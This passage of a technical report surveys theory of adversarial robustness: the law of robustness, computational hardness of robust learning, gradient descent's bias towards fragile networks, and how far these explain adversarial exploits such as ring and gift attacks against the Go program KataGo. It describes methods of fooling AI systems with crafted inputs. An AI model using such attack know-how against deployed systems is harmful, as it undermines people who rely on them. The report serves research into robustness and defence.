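- **Bounded parameters.** The output must vary smoothly with the parameters, and their size must not exceed a fixed power of $n$ and $d$. Otherwise a few enormous parameters could store a great deal of information in their digits. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law fails without this limit for networks with three layers.

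The proof starts from one fixed function, chosen before the data. Under isoperimetry, such a function can rarely be near +1 on some random inputs and near −1 on others, so the probability that it fits all $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. If a model can represent $N$ different functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most $N$ times that bound. Fitting the data therefore requires $N$ to be at least about $e^{nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ bounded parameters has roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

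Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is nearly the best possible. A rule can store each training input and its label, using $n(d+1)$ numbers, and place a smooth bump of the right height at each stored point. This fits the data with a constant $L$, but it only memorises the examples, so it may be useless on new inputs. The law describes what a smooth fit requires and does not guarantee that a large model will be robust.

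They compare the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. They assume that the images really vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, which puts $nd$ between one and ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, the law would require 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks trained on it for robustness by 2021 had 100 million to a billion.

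Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure depends especially heavily on an assumed effective dimension of a few thousand. Another estimate they cite is about 40, which would lower $nd$ to about 560 million parameters, within the range of existing networks. They note that a tightly packed cluster of images behaves as though it had more dimensions, so the smaller figure is not necessarily right.

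The factor $d$ also depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this condition and gets a lower bound of only about $\sqrt{n/p}$, which does not grow with the dimension. Bubeck and Sellke argue that the original law can still hold when images lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than pixels. But the searches for poorly connected error regions in CIFAR-10 give reason to doubt that photographs are concentrated enough.

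The original law applies to functions with numerical outputs, and a function's Lipschitz constant can be large because of a single steep spot that few inputs are near. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) prove a version for classifiers that uses the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier answers differently. Under similar conditions, a classifier with about $n$ parameters that fits noisy labels must have a small average distance, and achieving a large average distance takes about $nd$ parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger distances.

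Adding parameters cannot always produce this distance, because when the data form a single isoperimetric cloud, concentration of measure keeps most inputs close to the boundary between two large classes. The requirement of $nd$ parameters is therefore most informative when the data form several separate clouds, and von Berg and colleagues say their result extends to this case.

Under these laws, a model that meets the conditions but is too small cannot fit the data smoothly, whatever the training method. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does not avoid the limit. Bubeck and Sellke point out that their law does not apply if training stops before the model memorises the noise.

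### Too little computing time

A learner may have enough examples and a suitable form of rule and still be unable to find the right rule in a reasonable time. A simple construction of such a case starts with a yes-or-no rule $c$ that no fast algorithm can learn from examples. We then build each input of a new task from an input $x$ of $c$ by writing every bit of $x$ three times and adding the answer $c(x)$ as a final bit.

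Ordinary learning is trivial because the final bit is always the label. An attacker who can flip one bit makes the final bit unreliable, but a robust rule still exists. It takes a majority vote within each group of three bits to recover $x$, then calculates $c(x)$. However, a fast learner that found any robust rule for the new task would also have learned $c$. To predict $c(x)$ for a new $x$, one could triple each bit of $x$, append a 0 and apply the robust rule, which must return $c(x)$ even if the 0 is wrong.

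Theorems of this kind need an assumption, because nobody has proved that the relevant problems are hard for every *polynomial-time* algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Bubeck, Price, Razenshteyn and others, and separately Degwekar and colleagues, built tasks that are hard to learn robustly if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, even though the data contain enough information to do so. Gourdeau and colleagues assume only that some class of rules is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. If that class stays hard for learners that can request labels for inputs they choose, the robust task also stays hard for them.

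Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn avoid unproved assumptions by restricting the algorithm. In the *statistical query* model, a learner can't access individual examples and can only obtain averages of chosen quantities over the data, each with a small error. Many standard methods can work this way, including versions of gradient descent, the usual way of training networks. For the task the researchers construct, a robust rule exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it, but any statistical query learner needs more than polynomial time.

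The cryptographic results show that no fast algorithm can learn the robust rule, if the cryptographic assumption is true. The statistical query result needs no such assumption, but it rules out only statistical query algorithms, and other kinds can sometimes do better. For example, a learner that sees individual noise-free examples can solve a set of equations to quickly find which bits determine whether a sum is odd or even, which a statistical query learner cannot do. All these tasks are artificial, so the results leave open whether computation is the obstacle to learning a robust rule for photographs.

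### Errors that exist but are hard to find

Attackers have limited computing time too. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) use this limit to protect a classifier that has errors close to many of its inputs. They use a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with the matching public key.

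Each input $x$ comes with a signature and a public key, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid. An attacker who changes $x$ into a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong has to forge a new signature, which would take too long. The attacker could avoid forgery by replacing the public key with one whose secret key they know, so Garg and colleagues encode the public key so that changing it would exceed the perturbation budget. An attacker with unlimited time could succeed by trying every possible signature.

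They give another construction for classifiers that must always answer. Fast attackers almost never succeed against it, but attackers with unlimited computation can reduce its accuracy to about 50%. The construction requires someone to produce specially protected inputs, and ordinary photographs don't have this protection.

This protection is unavailable when an input's coordinates are independent, because fast attacks can then find the errors that concentration guarantees. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) give such an attack in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* It needs only to query the model, look up true labels and draw fresh inputs from the distribution. They adapted it from ways of rigging a joint coin toss, in which a cheater changes a few contributions to push the outcome towards a chosen side.

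The two results are compatible because the coordinates of a signed input are not independent. The signature depends on the rest of the input. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If fast attackers do worse than unlimited ones on inputs that a fast program can generate, then a fast program can also generate puzzles that almost always have solutions but that no fast algorithm can solve.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

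In October 2026, one widely used hardness assumption turned out to be false. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some setting of $n$ yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of simple conditions, each involving three variables. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* said that every algorithm for it needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI proved this false with an algorithm whose running time is roughly

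$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the hypothesis. The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a stronger version for conditions with more variables, is also false.

In the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that a consequence of a false hypothesis may still be true, even though the proof that relied on it no longer holds. He also stresses that the algorithm does not speed up every problem whose solutions are easy to check, because translating many of these problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

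Most of the results on robust learning did not rely on the hypothesis.

| Result | Hardness assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data, form and size | None | None |
| Statistical query separation | None, but covers only that kind of algorithm | None |
| Cryptographic separations | Standard cryptography is secure against fast algorithms | None |
| Gourdeau and colleagues' computational result | Some class of rules is hard to learn | None |
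| Garg and colleagues' short signatures | Some functions take exponential time to reverse | Rules out some candidate functions |
| Any running-time bound that assumes either hypothesis | One of the two hypotheses | Loses its support |

The cryptographic results still hold because they assume only that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. The new running time for 3-SAT still grows much faster than any fixed power of $n$.

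The signatures used by Garg and colleagues are a closer case. They can be built from functions that are quick to calculate but take exponential time to reverse. Reversing such a function reduces to a 3-SAT problem with about one variable per logical operation. If a function of $n$ bits takes only about $n$ operations, the new algorithm reverses it in less than exponential time, so no function that simple can be hard enough. If it takes $n^2$ operations, the algorithm is slower than trying all $2^n$ inputs. The construction could also use functions that are somewhat easier to reverse, with longer signatures.

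The last row matters for more precise claims, such as a bound on the time a learner needs to find a robust halfspace. Researchers often used the two hypotheses to argue that a known algorithm was close to the fastest possible, and any bound proved that way now needs another argument. In practice, the refutation gives neither learners nor attackers a new tool. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

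## Does ordinary training choose fragile solutions when robust ones exist?

A learner may learn a fragile rule even when it has enough examples, parameters and computing time to learn a robust one. Many settings of a large network's parameters fit the same training data, but gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, tends to reach only some of them. This tendency is called its *implicit bias*. The solutions it favours often do well on new data, but several theorems show that they can also be easy to attack.

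### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear rules, which add up weighted inputs. Suppose a linear rule has 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs of the inputs are unrelated to those of the weights, the total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker who moves every input by 0.02 in the worst direction shifts the total by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2, enough to reverse its sign in 95% of cases. Random changes of the same size typically shift it by only 0.02. With a million inputs, and weights of ±0.001 to keep the standard deviation at 1, the attacker needs to move each input by only 0.002 for the same effect.

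Linearity alone does not make a rule fragile. The average-brightness classifier for dark and bright images is linear but robust, because all the pixels support the right answer. The argument works when the contributions mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, making their total much smaller than it would be if they all had the same sign.

The single-step attack tests the argument, since it works best if the loss keeps rising in the direction in which it first rises. On MNIST digits, with changes of up to 0.25 to each pixel value, the attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Averaging twelve such networks gave an error rate of 91.1%, so the weakness was not specific to individual networks.

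A linear rule is also confident about any input far enough from its decision boundary, whatever the input looks like. This fits the measurements by Salvatore and colleagues, who found that ordinary networks' class regions have nearly full dimension. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the deeper network confidently labelled almost all images of pure noise as digits. A different design, which recognises a class only near a stored point, did not do this. It still misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Such designs are harder to train well, and Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that what makes models easy to optimise also makes them easy to perturb.

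### Networks with random weights

Training usually starts from random weights, and mathematicians can analyse a network at that point without knowing what it will learn. Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies an *activation function* to the sum. The most common one, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with 0.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and inputs of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. Their proof has three parts:

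1. The output is typically about 1 in size.
2. The gradient, which gives the direction and rate of steepest change, also has a length of about 1.
3. The gradient hardly changes when the input moves by much less than $\sqrt d$.

A single step of length about 1 along the gradient can therefore reverse the output's sign. If $d = 10{,}000$, the input has length 100, and a step of length 2 reverses the sign about 95% of the time in a very wide ReLU network, as with the linear rule. The step switches fewer than 1% of the neurons on or off, so the network behaves almost linearly along it.

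Other researchers have proved similar results for different depths and widths.

| Result | Layers | Condition on width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* | Any fixed number | Each layer is much narrower than the one before | Many small steps |
| Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, ReLU | Two | Somewhat more than $d$ neurons, but fewer than about $e^{d^{0.24}}$ | One step |
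| Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, smooth activations | Two | Less than exponential in $d$ | One step |
| Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* | Any fixed number | The narrowest layer exceeds a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
| Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* | Two or more | No upper limit | One step |

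Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width by proving only that the network is nearly linear along the attacker's path, not everywhere around the input. Depth still needs a limit, because Bartlett and colleagues show that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of $d$, a random ReLU network can give almost the same output for every input, so an attacker cannot reverse it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends this work to convolutional networks.

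These results do not depend on how the data are spread, unlike the geometric theorems. Daniely and Schacham note that their theorem holds even when some other classifier is robust on the same inputs. But a random network has learned nothing, so reversing its answer does not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Training might also remove the near-linear behaviour, a question Bartlett and colleagues leave open. Daniely and Schacham offer a little evidence that the fragility survives training. They trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. With the images scaled to length 28, changes of only a few units could fool the networks on most images.

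### Smaller parameters, weaker defences

Results on trained networks start from a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. It covers ReLU networks trained with standard classification losses by *gradient flow*, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network fits all its training examples well enough, its parameters keep growing, but their proportions settle down. They approach a solution, or at least a candidate that meets the first-order conditions for one, of the problem

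$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every example } i$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output and $y_i$ is +1 or −1. Training therefore favours the smallest parameters that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear rule, this puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, but for a network with a hidden layer, it can put the boundary close to them.

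*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example with 10,000 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions. Input $i$ has the value 100 in coordinate $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and half the inputs belong to each class. Two networks, each with one neuron per training input, fit these data.

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's weight on its own coordinate | 0.02 | 0.01 |
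| Constant added to each neuron's total | −1 | 0 |
| Score on every training input | +1 or −1, correct | +1 or −1, correct |
| Change needed to reverse an answer | At least 50 | Less than 3 |

In the robust network, each input activates one neuron and leaves the others far below their activation threshold, whereas in the fragile network the others are exactly at the threshold. An attacker can add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the opposite class. Each change adds 0.0004 to the opposing score, and together they add 2, changing the output from +1 to −1. The total change to the input has a length of about 2.8. Training favors the fragile network because its parameters are smaller than the robust network's.

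Vardi and colleagues then prove that every solution gradient flow can approach has this kind of weakness if the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another and there are not too many of them. The result holds for any number of neurons and any starting point that leads to a good fit. A single pattern, added for one class and subtracted for the other, fools the network on every training example. The pattern depends only on the training data, so it also fools every other two-layer network trained this way. This would explain why attacks often transfer between networks.

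For random inputs, the theorem covers only training sets of up to roughly $\sqrt d$ examples, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions and up to $d^{1.5}$ training examples. One small pattern still reversed the network's answer on every example whose score was close to the lowest, and these examples made up at least 92% of the total. Increasing the number of neurons from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

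### Averaging the features of a class

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for new inputs without requiring a small training set. The data form $k$ clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, and the cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other. A network with one neuron per cluster is accurate and withstands changes of up to $\sqrt d/8$. Gradient flow also leads to an accurate network, but a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ fools it on almost every input.

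The trained network is fragile because it responds to all $k$ cluster directions at once. A linear rule shows the effect. In 10,000 dimensions with 100 clusters whose centres are at right angles, the rule's weights could be the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, divided by 10,000. Every centre then scores +1 or −1. An attacker who moves an input one unit along each of the 100 directions can change the score by 0.01 per direction, or 1 in total, which is enough to bring a centre's score to zero. The combined move has length 10, whereas the network with one neuron per cluster withstands moves of length up to 50 from the centres.

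Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, traced how gradient descent reaches such a solution from small random weights. Each update moves a positive neuron's weights slightly towards every positive example that activates it and slightly away from the negative ones. The labels don't distinguish one positive cluster from another, so the neuron's weights end up close to an average of all the positive centres. This result confirms a conjecture by Min and Vidal in this setting.

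Feature averaging, like superposition, attributes the fragility to the network instead of the data. Each cluster centre is a strong feature that an attacker would have to change a lot, but training combines these robust features into a fragile one. A perturbation that adds a little of every positive centre still carries real information about the positive class, so another network could learn from it.

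If networks are fragile because their labels lack detail, more detailed labels should help. Li, Pan and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained to name the cluster, rather than just the class, learns the separate features and reaches the best possible order of robustness without adversarial training. They also report that more detailed labels improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet are still easy to fool, so apparently either ordinary class labels are not detailed enough or averaging is only part of the problem.

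### When the bias favours robustness

The bias does not always lead to a fragile solution. Min and Vidal proved that replacing ReLU with a polynomial version of it lets gradient flow find robust networks on clustered data. However, a robust solution may take too long to reach. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) trained a network of two ReLU neurons on two points, −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary toward 0, but for almost all starting weights, its distance from 0 after $t$ steps is still proportional to $1/\ln t$.

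The weights cause the delay because they determine the boundary's position, a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant set by the starting weights while its denominator grows only as fast as $\ln t$. The error that remains after 1,000 steps is halved only by about step one million, and halved again by about step one trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect the same slowness in larger networks, which can contain this two-neuron network as a part, but they prove it only for the two neurons. Faster methods exist for linear rules, but it is unclear whether they keep the same bias in networks.

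### How far the theorems reach

Most of these results on trained networks assume two layers, no convolution, idealised data and training almost to perfection. Networks in use are much deeper, and developers usually stop training earlier. The theorems are still closer to practice than the geometric ones in one respect, because they analyse gradient descent and explain why it can fail to find a robust solution that the same network could represent. They also show that the bias remains even in networks with as many parameters as the law of robustness requires.

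The theorems do not extend to every way of learning. Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, a learner that copies the label of the nearest example in the fragile network's training set is accurate and withstands changes of order $\sqrt d$. The theorems also do not cover every shortcut that gradient descent might prefer, such as the simple counting rule that Wu suspects in KataGo. They support the weakest sense of "inherent", in which current training methods fail to find a robust rule even though one exists.

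### What adversarial training changes

In a linear classifier, the effect of adversarial training is easy to calculate. An attacker who can change each input by $\varepsilon$ lowers every example's score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The logistic loss becomes

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(y\,w\cdot x \,-\, \varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\right)$$

An attack with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ can lower the score of a rule with 10,000 weights of size 0.01 by 2, but it can lower the score of a rule with a single weight of 1 by only 0.02. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strong inputs over many weak ones. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that gradient descent on the adversarial training loss tends towards the direction with the largest margin left after the attack, so its implicit bias favours robustness. An earlier proof required step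 sizes that shrink exponentially with $\sqrt d$.

For networks with hidden layers, the new loss at least penalises the averaged solution. In the example with 100 clusters, an attacker who can move an input a straight-line distance of up to 20 defeats the linear rule but not the network with one neuron per cluster. Gradient descent may still not find that network.

The choice of attack during training matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on single-step attacks, which cut its error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on single-step attacks still fail against attacks with many steps, and that training on the stronger attacks works better. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues say that explaining this difference is an open theoretical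 challenge. Their proof shows why one step defeats a nearly linear network, but does not address how training on such attacks changes the network.

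## Does any of these theories explain the Go exploits?

Most of the theories describe one small change to one input, while a Go adversary plays a whole game, with no limit on how far the final position may be from an ordinary one. A theorem can explain the exploits only if its conditions hold for Go positions. If they don't, the idea behind the theorem may still apply, but only as an analogy.

### How far away is an error in Go?

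Of the geometric theorems, the one about Hamming distance suits Go best, because each of the 361 points is empty, black or white and an attacker cannot change it by a fraction. Suppose KataGo misjudges 1% of positions, and leave out the 1% that lie furthest from an error. The theorem then gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{361}{2}}\left(\sqrt{\ln 100}+\sqrt{\ln 100}\right)\approx 58$$

This calculation is original to this report. It implies that if the points were independent, changing at most 58 of them would turn almost any position into one that KataGo misjudges. The figure would rise to 79 if KataGo misjudged only one position in a million. But even 58 points are 16% of the board, and changing that many would often change who is winning.

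The stones in a real position are also far from independent of one another. Players take turns, so the numbers of black and white stones stay close. They remove groups that have no liberties. Above all, they put their stones where they connect, surround or threaten something.

Counting only legal positions makes little difference. About 1.2% of the ways to fill the board are legal, and if all of those were equally likely, the bound would rise from 58 points to 81. Sensible play rules out far more positions. If each player had only three sensible moves at every turn, at most $3^{200}$ positions could arise after 200 moves, out of $3^{361}$ ways to fill the board. If those positions were equally likely, an error region covering 1% of them would be such a small share of all fillings that the formula would give 362 points, one more than the board has. With five sensible moves per turn, it would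 give about 239, roughly the typical difference between two random fillings. Three and five are guesses, but the theorem guarantees nothing useful with either.

Go programs may still make errors in positions close to ordinary ones, even if this doesn't follow from any theorem. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) looked for such errors by adding one or two "meaningless" stones to positions from 99 games between strong programs or professionals. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay inside one player's territory and, according to KataGo with a much longer search, hardly changed the winning chances. An attack succeeded if KataGo chose a good move in the original position but, after the stones were added, chose one that cut its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points.

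Against KataGo without search, one added stone was enough in 70% of games and two were enough in 92%. When KataGo examined 50 positions per move, one stone was enough in 4 of 19 games and two were enough in 13. In 90 of 100 sampled cases, amateur players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless.

These errors are much closer than 58 points, but they are sparse. A game counted as a success if any of its positions had such an error, and each game had about 600,000 altered positions to search. The search tested an average of about 128,000 of them per game before it succeeded or gave up. The geometric theorems would imply an error near almost every position, but this experiment did not measure how many positions have one.

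Lan and colleagues traced the errors to the network relying too heavily on the last move, which in ordinary games is usually a good guide to where to play next. When they averaged the network's move probabilities over two orders of the same moves, the success rate of one-stone attacks on the 19 games fell from 84% to 58%, and that of two-stone attacks fell from 100% to 89%.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered record shows KataGo choosing a pointless move, and that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win. This is a fair objection to the method as a way of beating KataGo, but it matters less here because the question is where the network makes errors.

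### Scattered errors or one shape?

If the exploits came from errors scattered across the space of positions, attackers trained separately should find unrelated ones. Most of the successful adversaries instead used rings, but many of them started from an adversary that already did, which weakens the evidence against scattered errors. The strongest evidence is the adversary that leaves its stones in atari, which started from a version that did not use rings and learned to build them anyway. The gift adversary had the same starting point but found a different exploit, so rings are not the only weakness that attackers can find.

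A fault in one kind of structure can have few ordinary inputs near it, as with the half-spaces that Prescott and colleagues found in CIFAR-10. A typical mid-game position does not contain a large ring with an enemy group inside and a second wall outside, and building that structure can take the adversary most of a game. The theorems allow errors to cluster like this, but they contain nothing specific to rings.

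Tseng and colleagues also tested their adversaries on smaller boards, against victims with 512 visits. The gift attack and the last adversary from the nine rounds began to work at 11×11, while the atari attack needed 15×15. With the same 1% figures, the Hamming bound falls smoothly from 28% of the points at 11×11 to 16% at 19×19, whichever attack is used. The different thresholds therefore seem more likely to reflect how much room each attack's shape needs. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the adversaries trained mostly on full-size boards and the victims play closer to perfectly on small ones.

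### An unbeatable strategy exists

The superko rule makes Go finite. No board position can occur twice, there are at most $3^{361}$ of them, and two passes in a row end the game. Every possible game therefore ends, and a method called *backward induction* finds the best play:

1. Give every finished game its score.
2. Go back one move. Black would choose the continuation with the best score for Black, and White the one with the best score for White. That choice gives the earlier position a value.
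3. Repeat until the empty board has a value.

Each "position" has to include the history of the game, because the superko rule makes the legal moves depend on that history. If both sides play perfectly, Black wins by a fixed margin $m$.

White normally receives extra points, called *komi*, to make up for moving second. If the komi equals $m$, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. With any other komi, one colour can guarantee a win. The other colour can still limit its loss against any opponent to the difference between $m$ and the komi by playing for the best score.

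So in Go, exploitability is not inherent in the strongest sense. No computer could carry out this induction, but avoiding the known exploits requires far less than perfect play. Tseng and colleagues note that a person could stop every ring attack they illustrate by capturing the inner group in time, and could stop the gift attack by not offering the gift. A player that did both and otherwise matched KataGo would resist all of these attacks.

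### Is Go simply too hard to compute?

Researchers in computational complexity study how the work of finding the winner in Go on an $n \times n$ board grows with $n$. In 1983, J. M. Robson proved that deciding who wins from a given position under Japanese rules is *EXPTIME-complete*. EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial $p$. "Complete" means that Go belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

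Demaine and Hearn's *Playing Games with Algorithms* explains that this is an unusually strong result. Some problems in EXPTIME provably need exponential time, so Go does too, and the proof doesn't rely on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. No polynomial-time algorithm can play perfectly from every position on every size of board.

Robson's result depends on how the rules treat repetition. Japanese rules forbid only the immediate recapture of a single stone, so longer cycles are possible and a game can go on forever. KataGo's attackers played under superko, where a player may need to remember an exponentially long history to know which moves are legal. Hearn explains on a computer-Go mailing list that both halves of Robson's proof fail under superko. Lichtenstein and Sipser had shown in *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard* that Go is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial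 amount of memory, and an exponential amount is known to be enough to solve it.

Bläser and Czerner (2026) narrowed this gap in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete for Exponential Space*. They proved that superko Go is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory if the input includes a compact circuit that recognises every earlier position. The question is still open if the input is only a position, or a position with its history written out in full.

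The complexity theorems don't explain a loss on a 19×19 board, because they describe how difficulty grows as boards get larger, and 19×19 is a single finite case. They also concern perfect play from the hardest positions anyone can construct, while the exploited programs lose to a novice-level opponent in positions a beginner could save. Counting the liberties of a ring is easy for an ordinary program. Hearn himself doubts that the complexity results matter for computer Go.

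The difficulty of perfect play implies at most that KataGo must have weak spots somewhere. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already found the easy ones.

Handicap games show that the exploits don't reflect a general lack of strength. In July 2026, the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo played a match in which KataGo gave him two extra stones. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, he lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points. Pelrine, an amateur, used the ring attack to beat a KataGo bot that he had given nine extra stones.

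### Did the programs learn fragile features?

The theory of Ilyas and colleagues, in its broad form, fits Go well. Training picks up patterns that predict the answer, and an attacker creates inputs where those patterns mislead. If Wu is right, KataGo's method of counting eyes or liberties is such a pattern, since it works for almost every group but fails on a ring. The network's reliance on the last move is another example.

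The theory also leads us to expect programs trained on similar data to share weaknesses, and they do. Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with similar self-play settings to compare with their transformer. The adversary trained to beat the transformer was also very effective against the convolutional network, which it had never trained against.

The formal definition fits the Go exploits much less well. Under it, a useful feature is non-robust if the worst change within a set budget makes it disagree with the truth on average. Suppose the budget in Go is two changed stones, and a count gives the right verdict on a group in 99.9% of ordinary positions. If each right verdict scores +1 and each wrong one −1, the average is 0.998. Most ordinary positions are nowhere near having a weak ring, and a few stones cannot create one, so an attacker could reverse few of these verdicts.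 If the attacker could reverse 1% of them, the average would fall to about 0.978, and the count would still be a robust feature.

If the attacker's budget is unlimited, the definition fails in the opposite direction. An attacker who can replace the whole position can change who is really winning, so every feature becomes non-robust, even a perfect one. There is no obvious budget that would allow the ring attack without also letting the attacker change the real winner.

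Go also lacks the trade-off between ordinary and robust performance that Tsipras and colleagues proved for a task whose robust feature is sometimes wrong. The position and its history determine the result of perfect play, and a count that handled rings correctly would also be right everywhere else. Tseng and colleagues say that Go has no fundamental conflict between the two kinds of performance.

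The nine rounds of defence training made the team's network somewhat weaker at ordinary play. A network of limited size may have to give up some ordinary skill to handle rings. But the team also simplified the training by switching off several of KataGo's usual self-play settings, such as handicap games and varied komi, and by using only one set of rules. Any of these changes might have weakened the network. KataGo kept getting stronger in its main training run while that run included ring positions, although in a much smaller proportion.

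Finally, people handle altered photographs well partly because they ignore the faint patterns that networks use, but they handle the Go exploits well because they see something that the programs miss. The programs seem to lack a robust feature rather than depend on a fragile one that people cannot see.

### A relabelling experiment for Go

The relabelling experiment that supports the theory for images could be adapted to Go:

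1. Take positions from ordinary games in which a long search is confident about the winner and KataGo's network agrees without searching.
2. Add meaningless stones, as Lan and colleagues did, until the network names the wrong winner. Check with a long search that the real winner has not changed.
3. Label each altered position with the network's wrong answer.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these positions alone, then test it on unaltered positions with the correct winners.

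A Go player would say that every training label is wrong. A new network that learned from the visible position would therefore learn to pick the loser and score well below 50% on the test. A score above 50% would mean that the added stones carry patterns that help predict the winner in real games, but a score below 50% would not rule them out, since the network might rely more on the visible position.

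The experiment needs a control set with the same wrong labels but with meaningless stones placed at random, in case any stone inside a territory reveals who owns it. The experiment should also hide the order of moves from both networks, because otherwise the new network might learn only from the last-move signal that Lan and colleagues identified. The amount of computation seems manageable. By their figures, changing KataGo's estimate of the winner by at least 50 percentage points took about 6,000 network evaluations plus 68 checks of 800 evaluations each, so 100,000 altered positions would need around six billion evaluations.

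This would test small changes to the board, not the ring attack. Rings are harder to test because the victim nearly always makes the same mistake, which is to evaluate a dead ring as safe. A network trained only on those mistakes could get every label right by always outputting "safe". Adding rings that the victim correctly evaluates as dead would balance the labels, but it would also teach the new network something true about rings, which would make the result hard to interpret.

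### Were there too few examples?

The closest theoretical parallel to the shortage of rings is a task from Gourdeau and colleagues in which two bits always agree in the training data. Similarly, a correct count and a faulty one agree in almost every ordinary game of Go, so training on those games barely favors the correct count.

But that theorem applies to a learner that receives only random examples. A Go program can start from any position and play on to see who wins, which is close to being able to request labels. Wu used this ability when he started some of KataGo's games from ring positions. The shortage resulted from how the programs generated their games, and no theorem shows that it was unavoidable.

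There is good evidence that the vulnerability comes from the training games. Tseng and colleagues twice replaced their transformer with a larger one, which started with random parameters and learned from games the smaller networks had played. Both replacements quickly became vulnerable to the original adversary during this stage. The gift attack also fits this explanation, because the rule it relies on hardly ever matters in training games, and Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the gift positions too.

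A shortage of examples explains less about what happened after the shortage ended. The victim may have needed longer, since the nine rounds of defence took 282 processor-days, only 1.3% of what its original training took. But in the first round, its results against the adversary stopped improving after 14 of 61 days, which suggests that more games of the same kind would not have helped.

Training the victim on more *kinds* of ring might have helped. The adversaries kept changing the group inside the ring. It was small and alive in the first round, very large in the second, small again in the middle rounds, and built around repeated captures of single stones in the seventh and eighth. If the victim learns each kind separately, it may have seen too few. But no failed defence can refute this explanation, because one can always say that more kinds were needed. To test it, researchers could train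 victims on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of ring and measure how well each copes with kinds it has never seen.

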